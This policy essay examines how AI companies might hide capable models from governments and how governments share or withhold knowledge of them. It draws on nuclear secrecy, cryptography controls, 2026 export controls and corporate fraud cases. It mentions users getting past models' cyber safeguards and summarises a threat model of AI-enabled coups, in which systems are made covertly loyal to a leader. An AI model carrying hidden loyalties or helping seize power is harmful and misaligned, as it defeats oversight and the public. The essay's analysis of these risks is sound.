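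Anyone who passes on restricted data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they intended that result.

The Act also has a less famous clause that does more than the secrecy rule to help officials find a discovery. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material must describe it to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time. The secrecy rule only limits what inventors may tell other people, while this clause requires them to tell the government, though officials still depend on them to obey.

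### The *Progressive* case and SILEX

The main court fight over the doctrine began in early 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The Energy Department found out because a draft reached it before publication, and the editors themselves asked it to check the technical content.

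The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing while the case continued. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war, and that this risk outweighed the damage to press freedom. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

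The government lost control of the secret because a second outsider had worked it out. The same could happen with a discovery about AI, since several companies are working on similar problems and one may publish what another has kept secret.

SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, is apparently the only known technology that the US Energy Department declared restricted after a private company had developed it independently. The department classified parts of it in June 2001, but officials had known about the process for years. Its inventor, the Australian company Silex Systems, had licensed it in 1996 to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which the US government then owned, and the American and Australian governments had signed an agreement on developing it in 1999. Silex had revealed the technology because it needed a partner to make money from it. An AI company that can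 use a model in its own offices has less need of a partner.

### How did officials try to control cryptography?

Cryptography is a closer comparison with AI, because a single person can make an important discovery without uranium or any other material that the state controls. In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, issued secrecy orders on two encryption devices. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed one of them with a colleague. Carl Nicolai and three other private inventors in Seattle had designed the other, a voice scrambler. All of them had drawn attention to their work by applying for patents. They protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

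The inventors of RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods, described it in print in 1977 before they applied for a patent. A secrecy order on the application would have come too late to keep the method secret.

After the protests, the NSA tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, encouraged talks with academics, and in 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publishing. The NSA could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement let the NSA see results earlier, but only from researchers who chose to take part.

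The government also treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. In 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, but it then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the *Bernstein* case, like that of *The Progressive*, produced no lasting appeals ruling.

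New rules in January 2000 let people post encryption source code online without a licence if they sent officials a copy or the web address. Officials gave up most of their power to stop publication but still received notice of what people published.

### Export controls on AI models in June 2026

Export law became a secrecy tool for AI on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban also applied inside the United States, because export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country.

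According to the America First Policy Institute, the department acted after learning that users could get past the safeguards on the models' cyber capabilities. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use the models. On 26 June the department let Anthropic provide them to certain trusted partners, including the partners' foreign employees, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

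Anthropic had already released both models when the department acted, and the controls did not apply to any stronger, unreleased successor. A broader order could have covered every Anthropic model at least as capable as Mythos 5, but officials would still have needed Anthropic to identify those models, or some way to test them.

### What did the government say about cryptography in December 2026?

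A larger test of government secrecy came six months later. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House, issued a joint statement. They said American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. The statement did not identify the affected systems.

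The NSA issued its own call the same day, aimed mainly at the most sensitive military and intelligence networks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told these networks' operators and suppliers to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not claim that anyone had broken these methods.

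The federal government was already moving to post-quantum cryptography. President Trump had ordered a faster transition on 22 June, and a memorandum two days later, Vought (2026), *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, set out how federal agencies should carry it out. On 1 October, the NSA (2026) announced further measures for national security systems, citing the threat from quantum computers. In December, it also cited discoveries by AI companies as a reason to hurry.

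Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly backed the guidance. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he could not yet share all the details. By then the secret had spread beyond the companies that made the discoveries and the agencies they had told.

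### What did the press report?

On 3 December, The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA made the request weeks earlier. Neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied the request.

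According to Cornelißen's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026), the Financial Times also reported the request and attributed the NSA's alarm to unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic, not to the cryptography papers Anthropic had just released. A US official separately told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in those papers, but would not name the companies responsible. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* carries the Journal's report.

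Cornelißen also relays claims that the NSA had spent months using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption standards and was keeping the results secret, and that OpenAI had already isolated its own cryptography research from the rest of the company. If both claims are true, the NSA could have found some of the same weaknesses without being told, but its own tests would not have shown that a company had found them too.

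### What was only rumour?

Online rumours went much further than the officials or the newspapers. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that AI companies had a fast way to factor large numbers. RSA encryption is secure only because factoring such numbers is slow. He did not know how far to believe the rumours, but was almost certain that the companies had made some major cryptographic discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. He later crossed out the comment.

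People then read a lot into small clues. An Anthropic engineer pointed to a new group of cryptographers who had offered to review code-breaking discoveries. An organiser of a workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Elon Musk said he had heard from several people that someone had broken RSA. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency examined the claim. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

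On 30 November Anthropic published four papers based on work by an internal research version of Claude. One described a new way for a quantum computer to attack two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on mathematical structures called lattices. The attack is theoretical, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers supported the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing.

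There is no public evidence that anyone has found a fast way to break RSA. In its guidance, the NSA suggests using RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot upgrade yet, which would make little sense if the agency thought RSA was broken. This does not rule out a smaller advance against shorter keys. In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. The difficulty rises steeply with key length, so this was still very far from breaking the common 2,048-bit keys.

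Aaronson's broader guess proved more accurate than the claim about RSA, since the companies did have unpublished discoveries that worried the government. An official who had followed the rumours would have known that something was going on, but would probably have worried about the wrong encryption method.

### Did secrecy powers help the government find out?

Officials say the companies disclosed the December discoveries, and have not described using any secrecy power to obtain them. The reported pause was a request, not an order, which is consistent with the law, since neither patent secrecy nor the Atomic Energy Act obviously covers an unpatented weakness in an encryption method. The companies told the NSA about their work, and the NSA asked them to limit who else heard about it, an arrangement that resembles the voluntary review of the 1980s.

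If the companies accept the reported arrangement, the NSA will learn about new results in cryptography sooner, because the small team will coordinate with it. But fewer employees will be able to leak a result or report it to another official, and the NSA will depend heavily on what the team chooses to share. The arrangement also covers only cryptography, so it would not alert anyone to a model that was unusually good at AI research.

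These events also don't show that companies always come forward. The public knows about the December disclosures because the agencies announced them. If another company had found a weakness and told nobody, the agencies would have had nothing to announce, and the NSA would not have known to ask the company to pause.

### Would the threat of classification make companies hide more?

The June controls already gave companies a reason to disclose less, and a secrecy rule for AI could do more lasting damage. It could stop a company from selling a model and bar staff without security clearances, including foreign researchers, from working on it. Compensation might take years and cover only losses the company could prove. Managers could respond by testing a model less, so they would have no result to report.

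A company also has reasons to come forward. If it finds a flaw in common encryption, its own accounts, model weights and customer data are exposed too. It can't fix the whole internet alone, but the government can set standards and press other firms to upgrade. If a rival reported the same flaw first, the silent company would have to explain why it had left everyone at risk. In December the agencies praised the companies for disclosing responsibly and did not name them publicly, which makes disclosure look safer to the next company.

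These incentives are much stronger for a flaw than for a model. After a company reports a flaw, others can repair it and the company can carry on with its business. But a model that speeds up research is valuable to the company only while the company can keep using it. The threat of restriction is therefore most likely to encourage companies to hide this kind of model, which officials would also find hardest to detect.

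The government could reduce this effect by separating reporting from restriction. For example, it could promise companies that they would keep the right to use any model they reported on time, unless officials showed a court that the model was dangerous. A company that failed to report would lose that protection, which would make not reporting riskier, but only if officials had some chance of discovering the model another way.

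### Could a born-secret rule for AI survive in court?

Courts are most sceptical of rules that stop people from publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and said that any such ban carries a heavy presumption against it. A born-secret rule for AI would also cover what researchers discovered on their own. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that Florida could not permanently forbid a grand jury witness to reveal his own testimony, partly because he had known the information before he testified. A researcher could argue that her own mathematics deserves at least as much protection.

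The government's best answer would be the scale of the harm that disclosure could cause. Judge Warren accepted that argument for the hydrogen bomb, and a court might accept it for a working method of breaking the encryption that banks use. The court would be less likely to accept it for every paper on training better models, since most describe ordinary research.

Releasing a model's weights is harder to defend as speech. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, so the government could argue that they are a working machine rather than speech. It could more easily restrict the sale of access to a model, because that looks more like ordinary regulation of trade.

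The rule would also need a clear boundary. The Atomic Energy Act defines secret information by subject, and a physicist can usually tell whether her work is about bombs. If a rule for AI instead covered any model with a dangerous capability, staff could commit a crime by discussing a model whose dangerous capability they had not yet discovered.

A company that wants to hide its best model would have little reason to challenge a ban on disclosure. It could even cite the ban when reporters or members of Congress asked questions. Employees and academics who wanted to publish would be more likely to challenge it.

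A duty to report new models to the government in confidence would do far more to find a hidden system than a power to declare it secret, and it would probably be easier to defend because nobody would lose the right to publish. It would still face objections. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech, because those parts would have forced the companies to express views on contested subjects. A report limited to facts, such as a model's training compute and test scores, would avoid much of that problem. A company could also argue that its test results are trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property, so the law would need to control who in the government could read them.

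## What if a company tells only one part of the government?

A company that discloses a model to the government usually tells only a few people, perhaps a testing team at the Commerce Department or some officers at the NSA. Those people rarely have a duty to tell anyone else. The company could later say truthfully that the government knew, even if Congress, most agencies and every state government had never heard of the model.

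### Who gets left out?

| How the company discloses | Who learns | Who may be left out | Must anyone pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified testing | Cleared officials at the NSA and a few other agencies | States, the public, most congressional staff | Partly: intelligence agencies must inform two committees of Congress about their own activities |
| Informal briefing | Whoever attends | Everyone else, including later holders of the same jobs | No |
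| Agreement with CAISI | CAISI and the agencies it consults | Congress, the states, possibly security agencies | No |
| Report to California | The Office of Emergency Services | Washington and other states | No |

Classification is the strongest barrier, because it can make sharing the information a crime. An official needs a clearance and a "need to know" to read a classified test result, and the agency that holds the result largely decides who has that need. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do. California's officials would not normally learn that a model had passed the federal government's classified cyber threshold, even if the company had built it in San Francisco.

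Informal arrangements leave out the parts of government that weren't involved in making them. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a CNN report cited in GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*. No statute set the terms of the request, so none specified which committee or agency should be told about it.

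An agreement with a single agency, such as CAISI, is more formal, but CAISI may be losing influence. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House memorandum's passage on AI threats named security officials but not CAISI. CAISI kept testing models and coordinating with other agencies, but a company that had shown it a model could not assume that the most powerful officials had seen the results.

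Information given to one office may also reach another. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and so does the export control office that restricted Anthropic's models in June. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over the federal testing rules, says the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. A company might worry that whatever it told CAISI's testers would soon reach the export control office.

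Reports to California have the least reach, since the state does not have to forward them to the federal government. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised yearly report on incidents, but that report does not cover companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

### Does the law make agencies tell Congress?

The best-known duty to inform Congress concerns covert action, which American law defines as government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each operation in writing and report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of each party's leader in each chamber and its senior member on each intelligence committee.

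This duty does not cover a private company's capabilities, because a model that a company trains for its own use is not a government operation. If the CIA used the model in a covert operation, the president would have to report the operation, but he could do so without describing the model's other capabilities.

A broader rule requires intelligence agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, so the committees would have a good argument that they should be told about an NSA test of a company's model. But the agency could mention the test without passing on the scores. The rule does not cover CAISI's tests, because CAISI is not an intelligence agency.

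Even a member of Congress who gets a briefing may not be able to use it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He said he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. The public learned of the programme more than two years later. A senator briefed on a new AI model under the same conditions would struggle to judge what its test scores meant.

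### The secret testing framework

Congress could ask better questions if it knew what companies had agreed to tell the executive branch. Those terms should be in the voluntary framework that Trump's June order called for, but the White House has kept the framework from the public.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was complete by 3 August, and the next day officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Small or secretive developers are the most likely to be left out, and officials already know the least about them.

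Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman chose to disclose that his company had submitted Astra. When a company says nothing, a member of Congress cannot tell whether it refused a review, went through one or had no model to submit.

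Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It says that neither Congress nor the public has seen the framework, although selected companies have. The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, were involved.

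On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records, despite an agreement it had struck with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The index lists:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
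- 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release;
- a draft executive order from May, the only record that the government says covers the legal authority for the framework.

The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing private firms to use unreleased models at a time when, if Protect Democracy is right, Congress had not seen the rules for choosing those firms.

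The government withheld the framework partly under the Freedom of Information Act's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But in August a White House official had called the framework unclassified, adding that officials were not going to "broadcast" such things to everyone. Officials may have classified it later, or only parts of it may be classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claim. Whatever a court decides, the Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so a congressional committee could demand the seven-page framework.

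In July, four agencies launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House has not named the companies taking part or disclosed their terms. A company could presumably report flaws there that a hidden model had found, without disclosing the model to officials.

### Mythos and the divided agencies

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how unevenly knowledge of a model can spread within the executive branch. In February 2026, the Defense Department moved to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed over how the military could use its AI. But in April, the White House was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

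Three days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was already using the model. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. Soon afterwards the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies for its classified networks, but Anthropic was not one of them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

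If Axios was right, one part of the department had first-hand experience of a very capable hacking model while the department's leaders were telling a court that Anthropic's tools were a threat. The defence secretary could have ordered the NSA to share what it knew, but it isn't publicly known whether he did. A company in a feud like this has a reason to show a new model to an agency that wants it and avoid officials who might punish the company.

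The public heard about the intelligence agencies' tests from a senator. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that he was relaying a private briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The quotation spread online without the context that this was an authorised test on the government's own networks.

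Later that month an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account. The official said Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Exploiting them would have been much more serious. The NSA declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell whether Warner had overstated the result or the official had understated it. A lawmaker without a seat on the Intelligence Committee would have had the same difficulty and might have based a vote on either account.

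### Should Washington see models before London?

The White House has also reportedly asked AI companies to let US agencies see new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. The request is understandable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all work with the British institute, and the US government would not want to learn from an ally that an American company had built a model that can hack.

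But the institute is also a competent tester that the president does not control. If a review in Washington took months, or officials told the company to share the model with nobody else, the institute would have no chance to find something the Americans had missed or to warn other parts of the US government. In 2024 the institute and CAISI's predecessor agreed to share information and test models together, but the agreement is not legally binding.

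### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Democratic committee chairs will set the hearings and will generally be able to issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey predicted that there would be a great many subpoenas.

A congressional committee could order a company to list every model it has trained above a certain size and hand over the test scores. A carefully written order would cover models the company never planned to release, which the executive branch's framework might not. The company could ask for confidentiality, but trade secrecy does not automatically excuse it from answering Congress, and lying in the answer is a crime.

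Congressional committees would find it harder to get information from the administration than from the company. The Senate can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a company, but the law that allows this excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity. Congress can refer a defiant official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Congress can also sue, but that is slow. A House committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, after Trump's first term had ended. AI companies could release and replace several generations of models in two years.

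The new majorities are also too small to enact a disclosure law if the president opposes it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

Information can also be divided among committees within Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one because it would take work from their committees. Without a panel, a company could brief a friendly committee and leave the rest uninformed. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry and intelligence. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what those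 contacts are willing to tell it.

### Could a partial secret help someone seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought consider the gravest consequence of keeping a system within a small circle. Their *AI-Enabled Coups* argues roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers. Those people can refuse, and refusals have defeated coups.
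2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work, so a leader would no longer need their consent. Developers could make the systems loyal to that leader, openly or in a way that is hard to detect.
3. Whoever controls the leading AI project could use its systems to speed up AI research and pull further ahead of everyone else.
4. A few people, such as a company's executives or a head of state, could then have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use this advantage before others knew enough to resist.

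If a company told only the president about its most capable systems, the president's circle would know what they could do, while the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain him would not. Both sides might like the arrangement, since the company would gain a protector and the president would gain a tool his opponents lacked. If the company told nobody, its own executives would have the advantage instead.

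Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when senior staff are using internal versions. They also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties in these systems. Under their proposals, companies would tell several independent bodies what their systems can do and how the companies use them, and would share powerful capabilities widely enough that no single group has them alone. Congress would oversee the government's own use of AI more closely.

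The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, which does not exist yet. The leading companies are also only months apart, so a rival might soon be able to help the other side, unless automated research lets one company pull far ahead. The executive branch has already gained some control over who uses the best models, which is far short of a coup but is a valuable power to exercise in private. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress.

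### The case for telling very few people

Governments have good reasons to limit who hears about a dangerous capability. Each additional person can talk to a reporter, be deceived by a spy or lose a laptop. Warner, for example, repeated at an open hearing what a general had told him privately. Even a vague disclosure can help a rival, because it is easier to look for a result when you know someone else has already achieved it. In late 2026, AI companies told the NSA about weaknesses in cryptography, and keeping the details secret gave network operators time to prepare.

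A Semafor column defends the secrecy of the federal framework on similar grounds. It accepts that secret tests do not inspire public confidence, but says their real use is to give the government a head start. Officials who learn early what a model can do in cyber offence and defence would want to keep that private anyway.

These arguments are strongest for technical details. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* suggests classifying the parts of a test that would help an attacker and publishing the rest, such as the criteria and the definition of a covered model. Officials could make the same distinction when they brief Congress. Congressional leaders don't need the model's weights or a list of unpatched flaws to understand that a company's system can break into government networks. If thousands of employees already know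 about a model, telling the Gang of Eight adds very little risk.

### What Truman wasn't told

The atomic bomb is the classic example of a government keeping a secret even from its own senior officials. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in military spending. That June he asked about an enormous plant near Pasco, Washington, where the army was going to make plutonium. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told him it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to stop asking. When Truman asked again in 1944, Stimson refused to explain.

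Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still received no proper briefing. President Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson told Truman that evening about an immensely powerful new explosive, but didn't give him a full account until 25 April, when he brought General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. The army dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Someone who favours narrow briefings could argue that they worked. Truman waited thirteen days for the details and then had more than three months before the bomb was used. Stimson had also told a few congressional leaders in 1944, because he needed them to keep approving money, and they kept the secret.

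Keeping the Manhattan Project secret from Vice President Truman did not stop Soviet spies inside it from sending reports to Moscow, and Stalin's government knew more about the bomb than Truman did. By the time he heard the full story, the project had spent most of its roughly $2 billion and the air force was training crews to drop the bomb. He had far less time than Roosevelt had to think about whether and how to use it.

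Truman's committee had earlier noticed the plant and had the authority to investigate, but it dropped the matter after one phone call from a trusted official. A committee that asked about a suspiciously large data centre today could get the same answer, and its members would have to decide whether to accept it.

Roosevelt's government owned the bomb project and he knew about it from the start, but the president himself might not know about a company's model. Delay would also matter more, because Truman's thirteen days would be about a fifth of a two-month internal lead. Stimson could have avoided that delay by briefing Truman when he became vice president in January, which would have let one more person into the secret.

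## How long have other companies and secret programmes stayed hidden?

Nobody can count the AI models that companies have hidden successfully, so the best evidence comes from other secrets. Volkswagen, the chemical company DuPont and the blood-testing company Theranos each hid technical facts from regulators for two to twenty years. Governments have kept secrets that involved far more people, but they could censor the press and imprison anyone who talked.

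| Secret | How long it lasted | Who knew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's emissions software | About 7 years of US sales, 2008–2015 | Dozens of employees and an outside engineering firm | Independent road tests |
| DuPont's findings on the chemical PFOA | About 20 years, 1981–2001 | No reliable count, but it included scientists, doctors and managers | Documents from a farmer's lawsuit |
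| Limits of Theranos's device | About 2 years of public testing, 2013–2015 | Laboratory staff and senior managers | Former employees and a reporter |
| The Manhattan Project | About 3 years, 1942–1945 | About 125,000 workers at its peak, few of whom knew its purpose | The US government's announcement, though Soviet spies knew earlier |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | 24 to 27 years, until 1997 | A small circle of British and American officials | GCHQ's own announcement |

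### What did the three companies do?

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. When the software detected a laboratory test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

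Regulators had tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, using a procedure the company knew. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They were working for a nonprofit that expected to show how clean diesels sold in America were. One of the two Volkswagens they tested emitted up to 35 times the limit.

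The researchers published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Dozens of people could have exposed the cheating earlier. About 40 employees deleted documents, and the engineering firm IAV helped to design the software while knowing that the cars broke the rules, as the Department of Justice found. One employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator the truth, but only in August 2015, when the regulator was already close to finding out.

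An AI company could prepare a model for a known government test, much as Volkswagen prepared its cars for emissions tests. But outsiders can't buy an internal model and try it themselves, as they could with a Volkswagen. Officials could also keep new Volkswagens off the market until the company explained itself, whereas an AI company doesn't need approval to sell its model.

DuPont's secret was more about what it knew of a chemical than about a product that outsiders could test. The company used PFOA, which hardly breaks down in nature, to make Teflon in West Virginia. In 1981 it learned of a study linking PFOA to birth defects in rats, and its own blood tests showed the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. By the mid-1980s it had also found PFOA in local drinking water. Federal law already required companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk,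 but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later alleged that DuPont had withheld these findings.

The findings came out because a farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued DuPont over his dying cattle. The company had to hand over its files, and in March 2001 Tennant's lawyer, Robert Bilott, sent the EPA a 972-page letter about them. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting liability. DuPont's duty to report had achieved little for twenty years because nobody checked whether the company obeyed it. AI companies also face lawsuits, and a judge could order one to produce records that mention an undisclosed model, though the court might keep them confidential.

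Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, but its own device could handle only a few of them, so it ran the rest on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. According to former employees, a state inspector who visited that December saw the room with the ordinary machines but not the one with Theranos's devices. The Wall Street Journal exposed the company in October 2015 with help from former staff. One of them, Erika Cheung, had also written to the federal laboratory regulator, which sent inspectors that autumn.

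Theranos kept its secret for the shortest time of the three companies, and its patients and doctors could notice a wrong result. A model that does only internal research is more like DuPont's studies, which were kept in the company's files.

### How much corporate fraud does anyone find?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, following the Enron scandal, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. If, for example, this scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of those clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1% of similar companies, then ordinary scrutiny would be finding about a third of the fraud.

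They got roughly that result from the real figures. In normal times, only about one corporate fraud in three comes to light, though the estimates range from 29% to 52% depending on the kind of misconduct counted. The true share could be lower, because even the closer scrutiny probably missed some cases. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

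A hidden model needs more staff and equipment than a false set of accounts, which should make it easier to find. But keeping a model secret may be legal, so there may be no victim to complain and no investigator looking for it.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than the obvious candidates, investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had good access to information or could earn a reward. The finding about auditors is a bad sign for the White House Accord, which relies on auditors that the companies hire.

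### How long have governments kept secrets?

The Manhattan Project stayed out of public view for about three years, until the United States announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Most of its workers did not know what they were making. Even so, army security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks of information about the project. Few of these leaks reached the public, partly because wartime censors had asked newspapers not to mention atomic research.

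The Manhattan Project was much less successful at hiding from a foreign government that was looking for it. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had already noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb. A lack of publications would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already don't publish many of their methods.

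GCHQ kept a mathematical discovery secret for much longer. In 1970 one of its staff, James Ellis, showed that two people could communicate privately without first sharing a secret key, which is now called public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ revealed this work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The work needed no factory and few people, and anyone who disclosed it risked prison under British law. Thousands of people had likewise kept quiet about Ultra, the wartime codebreaking programme, until the 1970s.

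But GCHQ lost its lead long before it disclosed its discovery. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and the inventors of RSA described a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977, less than four years after he found it. An AI company's rivals are often only months behind, so they could also catch up while its model was still secret.

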